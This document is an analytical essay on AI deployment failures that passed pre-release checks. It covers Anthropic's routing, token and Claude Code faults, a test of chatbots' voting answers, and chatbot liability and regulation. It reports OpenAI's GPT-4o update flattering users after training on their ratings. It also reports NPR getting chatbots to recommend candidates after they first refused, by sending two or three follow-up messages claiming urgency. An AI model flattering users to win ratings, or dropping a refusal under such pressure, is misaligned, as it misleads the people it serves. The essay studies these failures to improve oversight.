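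Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that spot checks in live use found a higher error rate than the pilot had. Between April and July, experts checked 0.3% of the summaries. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its information comes from ministers' answers and letters and six freedom-of-information responses. The Home Office refused to release the prompts or explain how it tests the tools.

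A 0.3% sample can be large enough to estimate an error rate if the tool produces enough summaries. If it had produced 50,000, experts would have checked only 150, and finding 15 errors among them would put the true rate between 6% and 16%. That range is too wide to show whether live use was worse than the pilot. The experts never saw the other 99.7% of summaries, so any errors in those were left for the caseworker to notice.

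## Failures that passed the checks

When a company publishes a detailed account of a failure, outsiders can learn which checks the faulty version passed and why. OpenAI published one in May 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in September 2025 and April 2026. Each company was explaining its own mistakes, so its account is hard to verify, but the accounts contain dates, figures and lists of checks that few operators make public.

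### Faults on some of the servers

On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads its load sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

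The fault affected far more people than you would expect from the 0.8% figure. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed an incorrect setting to servers that use Google's TPU chips. Its models then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

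The third fault, also from late August, had been hidden by an earlier workaround. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of probabilities. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could produce different top tokens. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote this code and believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the fault, which was in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The fault appeared only with certain settings and could vanish when somebody switched on debugging tools.

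Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on small canary groups. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the tests missed the decline users were reporting. Any average over all requests also diluted the effect of the routing fault.

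Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load change. To protect customers, privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which left the engineers with few other examples to study.

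Anthropic rolled back the faulty TPU setting on 2 September. It fixed the routing on 4 September, but didn't finish rolling out that fix on its own platforms until 16 September. It now tests for unexpected characters before deployment. It also replaced the fast method for choosing tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and developed more sensitive evaluations.

The company also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect that customers' requests are going elsewhere. Even if 500 test questions had followed the same path as customers' requests, only about 4 would have been misrouted in early August, compared with about 80 in the worst hour. Counting the short requests that reached the long-input servers would probably have exposed the fault much sooner, without anyone having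 to judge an answer.

### Changes to the product around the model

In March 2026, Claude Code users were complaining again. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers running its models and the API, which other software uses to call them, were working properly. The evaluations it added in 2025 may have helped, although Anthropic doesn't credit them in the update.

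In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the screen look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The trade-off went in the direction the tests had shown, but the company misjudged what its customers wanted. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher default. An operator who counted how many people kept the default would have wrongly concluded that they were happy with it.

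The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and became forgetful and repetitive.

This error passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been left idle, so quick tests did not trigger it. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning also hid the error in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

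Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the error when it used Opus 4.7 and had the related code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge needs the right material, though the account doesn't include a run of Opus 4.7 without the repositories. It also doesn't include the number of false alarms on sound code, so the reviewer's value as a routine check is still unclear.

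The third change was one line in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so the new line limited it to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the new line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

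A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, an evaluation needs about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Seeing the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and Anthropic didn't need to be certain the drop was real because removing a line has almost no downside.

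The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes this prompt. Changes that could make Claude less capable will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More of the company's staff will use exactly the version that customers have.

### An update that did well with users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

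The evidence before the launch was mixed. The offline evaluations, which score a model on stored questions, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but flattery can harm well-meaning ones. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery.

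OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. OpenAI also concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

That is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they felt this way about half of all updates, their unease would be weak evidence of a problem with any particular one. The company could have used the warning to design a specific test, such as giving both versions the same reckless plans and counting how often each endorsed them.

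The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and ratings were among the measures in the test. A model trained to get high ratings will tend to score well on them, whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began fully restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company responded quickly, probably because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations rather than on one route. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the fault.

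Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its launch process and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

### Voting questions: a test by outsiders

Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing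 a deadline.

Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each service supplied the same number of answers, the other four services averaged about 7%. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An operator who graded only the answers that users received would miss these failures. Gardner's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample or the model versions, so the margins of error for the individual services are unknown.

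McQue (2026) covered the test for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises Anthropic's dispute with the nonprofit over the result for Claude. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the researchers had done part of their work through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny gives no figures for that check, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

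The objection is plausible. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on the Claude.ai website that directs people to a nonpartisan voting guide, and a system prompt that applies to every conversation there. It also explains that Claude needs web search to know about recent events. A tester who used the API without search would get answers from older training data, in which registration deadlines may be out of date. The website's banner gives voters a way to check a wrong deadline but doesn't correct it.

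The API results also matter because a company that builds its own voter service on the API doesn't automatically get Claude.ai's safeguards, so its users may see the same wrong deadlines.

Anthropic had tested two of its models before the election season. On 600 requests, half of them harmful, the models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. In another test, of more than 600 questions about the elections, they started a web search in 92% and 95% of cases. Anthropic concluded that users were consistently getting up-to-date information, but neither test measured whether the date in an answer was right. A model can search, find last year's page and repeat the wrong date.

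An article in the Las Vegas Sun about a 2024 test of five models had already acknowledged that the developer interfaces used in the test don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) avoided the problem by using ChatGPT and Google's AI as an ordinary user would, and still found incomplete and inconsistent answers. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure isn't comparable with 13.9%, because it counts missing details as well as wrong ones.

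NPR also tested five chatbots by asking them to recommend candidates in New York. All five refused at first, but four produced lists of candidates that fitted the user's views after two or three messages, some of which said that the user was in a hurry. All five would have passed a test that asked only one question per conversation. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately sought this response. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of its US conversations in one week of September. Such a low rate limits the number of people affected but doesn't make the refusals more reliable.

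In response, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and Anthropic changed Claude's default instructions on voting advice. OpenAI had already connected ChatGPT to official voting data by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). For deadlines and polling places, giving a chatbot a source that is kept up to date is probably a better remedy than checking its answers more strictly.

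### Who answers for a wrong answer

After Air Canada's chatbot misled him about bereavement fares, Jake Moffatt applied for the reduced fare within a week, in November 2022. Moffatt, who lost money because of the error, was also the person who found it, and he emailed the airline for months and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023, nearly three months after the wrong answer, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

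Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for its website, including the chatbot.

That didn't make the company automatically liable for every error. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation by showing that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money by doing so. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't specify which checks would have been enough. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. An operator with records of its tests and error rates would at least have evidence to offer, though the ruling doesn't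 establish that this would be a defence. Business Law Today points out that the decision doesn't come from a court.

With interest and fees, the airline had to pay $812.02. If every wrong answer cost it that much and a review cost $4, reviewing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeded 0.5%. But few customers pursue a claim for a few hundred dollars, so the company's expected loss is much smaller than the customer's. An operator that bases its escalation threshold on its own losses will review fewer answers than the customers' losses would justify.

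The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone brings a claim, with the strictest for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or asylum decisions. Makers of these systems must design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. They must also collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people, monitor the systems in operation and keep logs.

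Most of these duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), but it didn't change the oversight duties. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, when the law takes full effect, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

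This disclosure is the main requirement for a broadband company's support assistant, which probably isn't high-risk. But an organisation that converts somebody else's system to a high-risk use takes on the maker's duties, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. The experiments with reviewers raise a different concern. The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but training didn't stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. The Act also sets no limit on the share of errors an overseer may miss, so an organisation could appoint a trained reviewer without ever measuring how many errors that person catches.

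### What the incidents have in common

The time between a change and its repair varied from days to more than a month:

| Change | Who or what it affected | Days until the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: wrong servers | At first 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 |
| Anthropic: stray characters | Some requests to three models | 8 |
| Anthropic: faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | About 10 for Haiku 3.5 |
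| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | Claude Code users who kept the default | 34 |
| Anthropic: deleted reasoning | Sessions left idle for over an hour | 15 |
| Anthropic: word limit | Claude Code users on three models | 4 |
| OpenAI: flattering update | ChatGPT users generally | About 5 |

Seven cases are too few to establish a firm pattern. The flattering update affected people generally and didn't last long, while the routing fault began with a small share of requests and lasted a month. The reasoning default lasted longest, but for a different reason. Anthropic knew what it had changed but took five weeks to accept that customers disliked it. The word limit didn't last long, partly because engineers were already investigating complaints when they released it.

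Several of the failures passed the checks because the tested system differed from the one customers used. Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code, and the company's evaluations in 2025 didn't run continuously on its production systems. The dispute over voting answers is about the same gap, but there an outsider did the testing. Hospitals have this problem too, as when the kidney model failed on a different image format.

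Other checks worked as designed but didn't cover the failure. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and Anthropic's election tests didn't grade factual accuracy. Running the same tests on more samples would not have helped in either case.

Combinations of changes also caused problems. OpenAI's changes had looked good separately, Anthropic's word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt edits, and removing the old workaround exposed an existing fault. Ten changes can form 45 pairs, so testing every combination is impractical. It's better to run the broadest tests on the final version and keep each change easy to undo.

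In most of these cases, someone noticed a problem well before the company acted. Users complained to Anthropic in early August 2025, and OpenAI's testers were uneasy before the launch. It was hard to connect a vague complaint with a specific cause. A chart of daily complaints that marks every release and settings change would take little work, and it would have shown complaints jumping on 29 August, the same day as the load balancing change.

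### Why published incidents are a selected sample

These reports can't show how often checks fail. Suppose a company proposes 100 harmful changes in a year and its checks stop 95 of them. Users notice three of the remaining five, and the company publishes a report on only one. If the checks had stopped only 10 of the 100, readers might still see just one report.

The same selection effect makes users look better at finding faults than they are. A fault that internal tests catch before release seldom becomes a public incident, and a fault that goes undetected by both tests and users can't become one. Published cases are therefore mostly faults that people readily notice, such as flattery, forgetfulness or Thai characters in an English sentence. A wrong tax threshold or an unnecessary refusal is much less likely to lead to an investigation.

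Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, and did so in 2025 because of the scope and complexity of the faults. Two of the three company accounts come from Anthropic, which may reflect its openness more than the quality of its checks. Moffatt's case became public because one customer kept a screenshot and pursued a claim for $880. To judge how well a company's checks work, outsiders would also need to know how many faulty changes the checks stopped and what regular random samples from live use showed.
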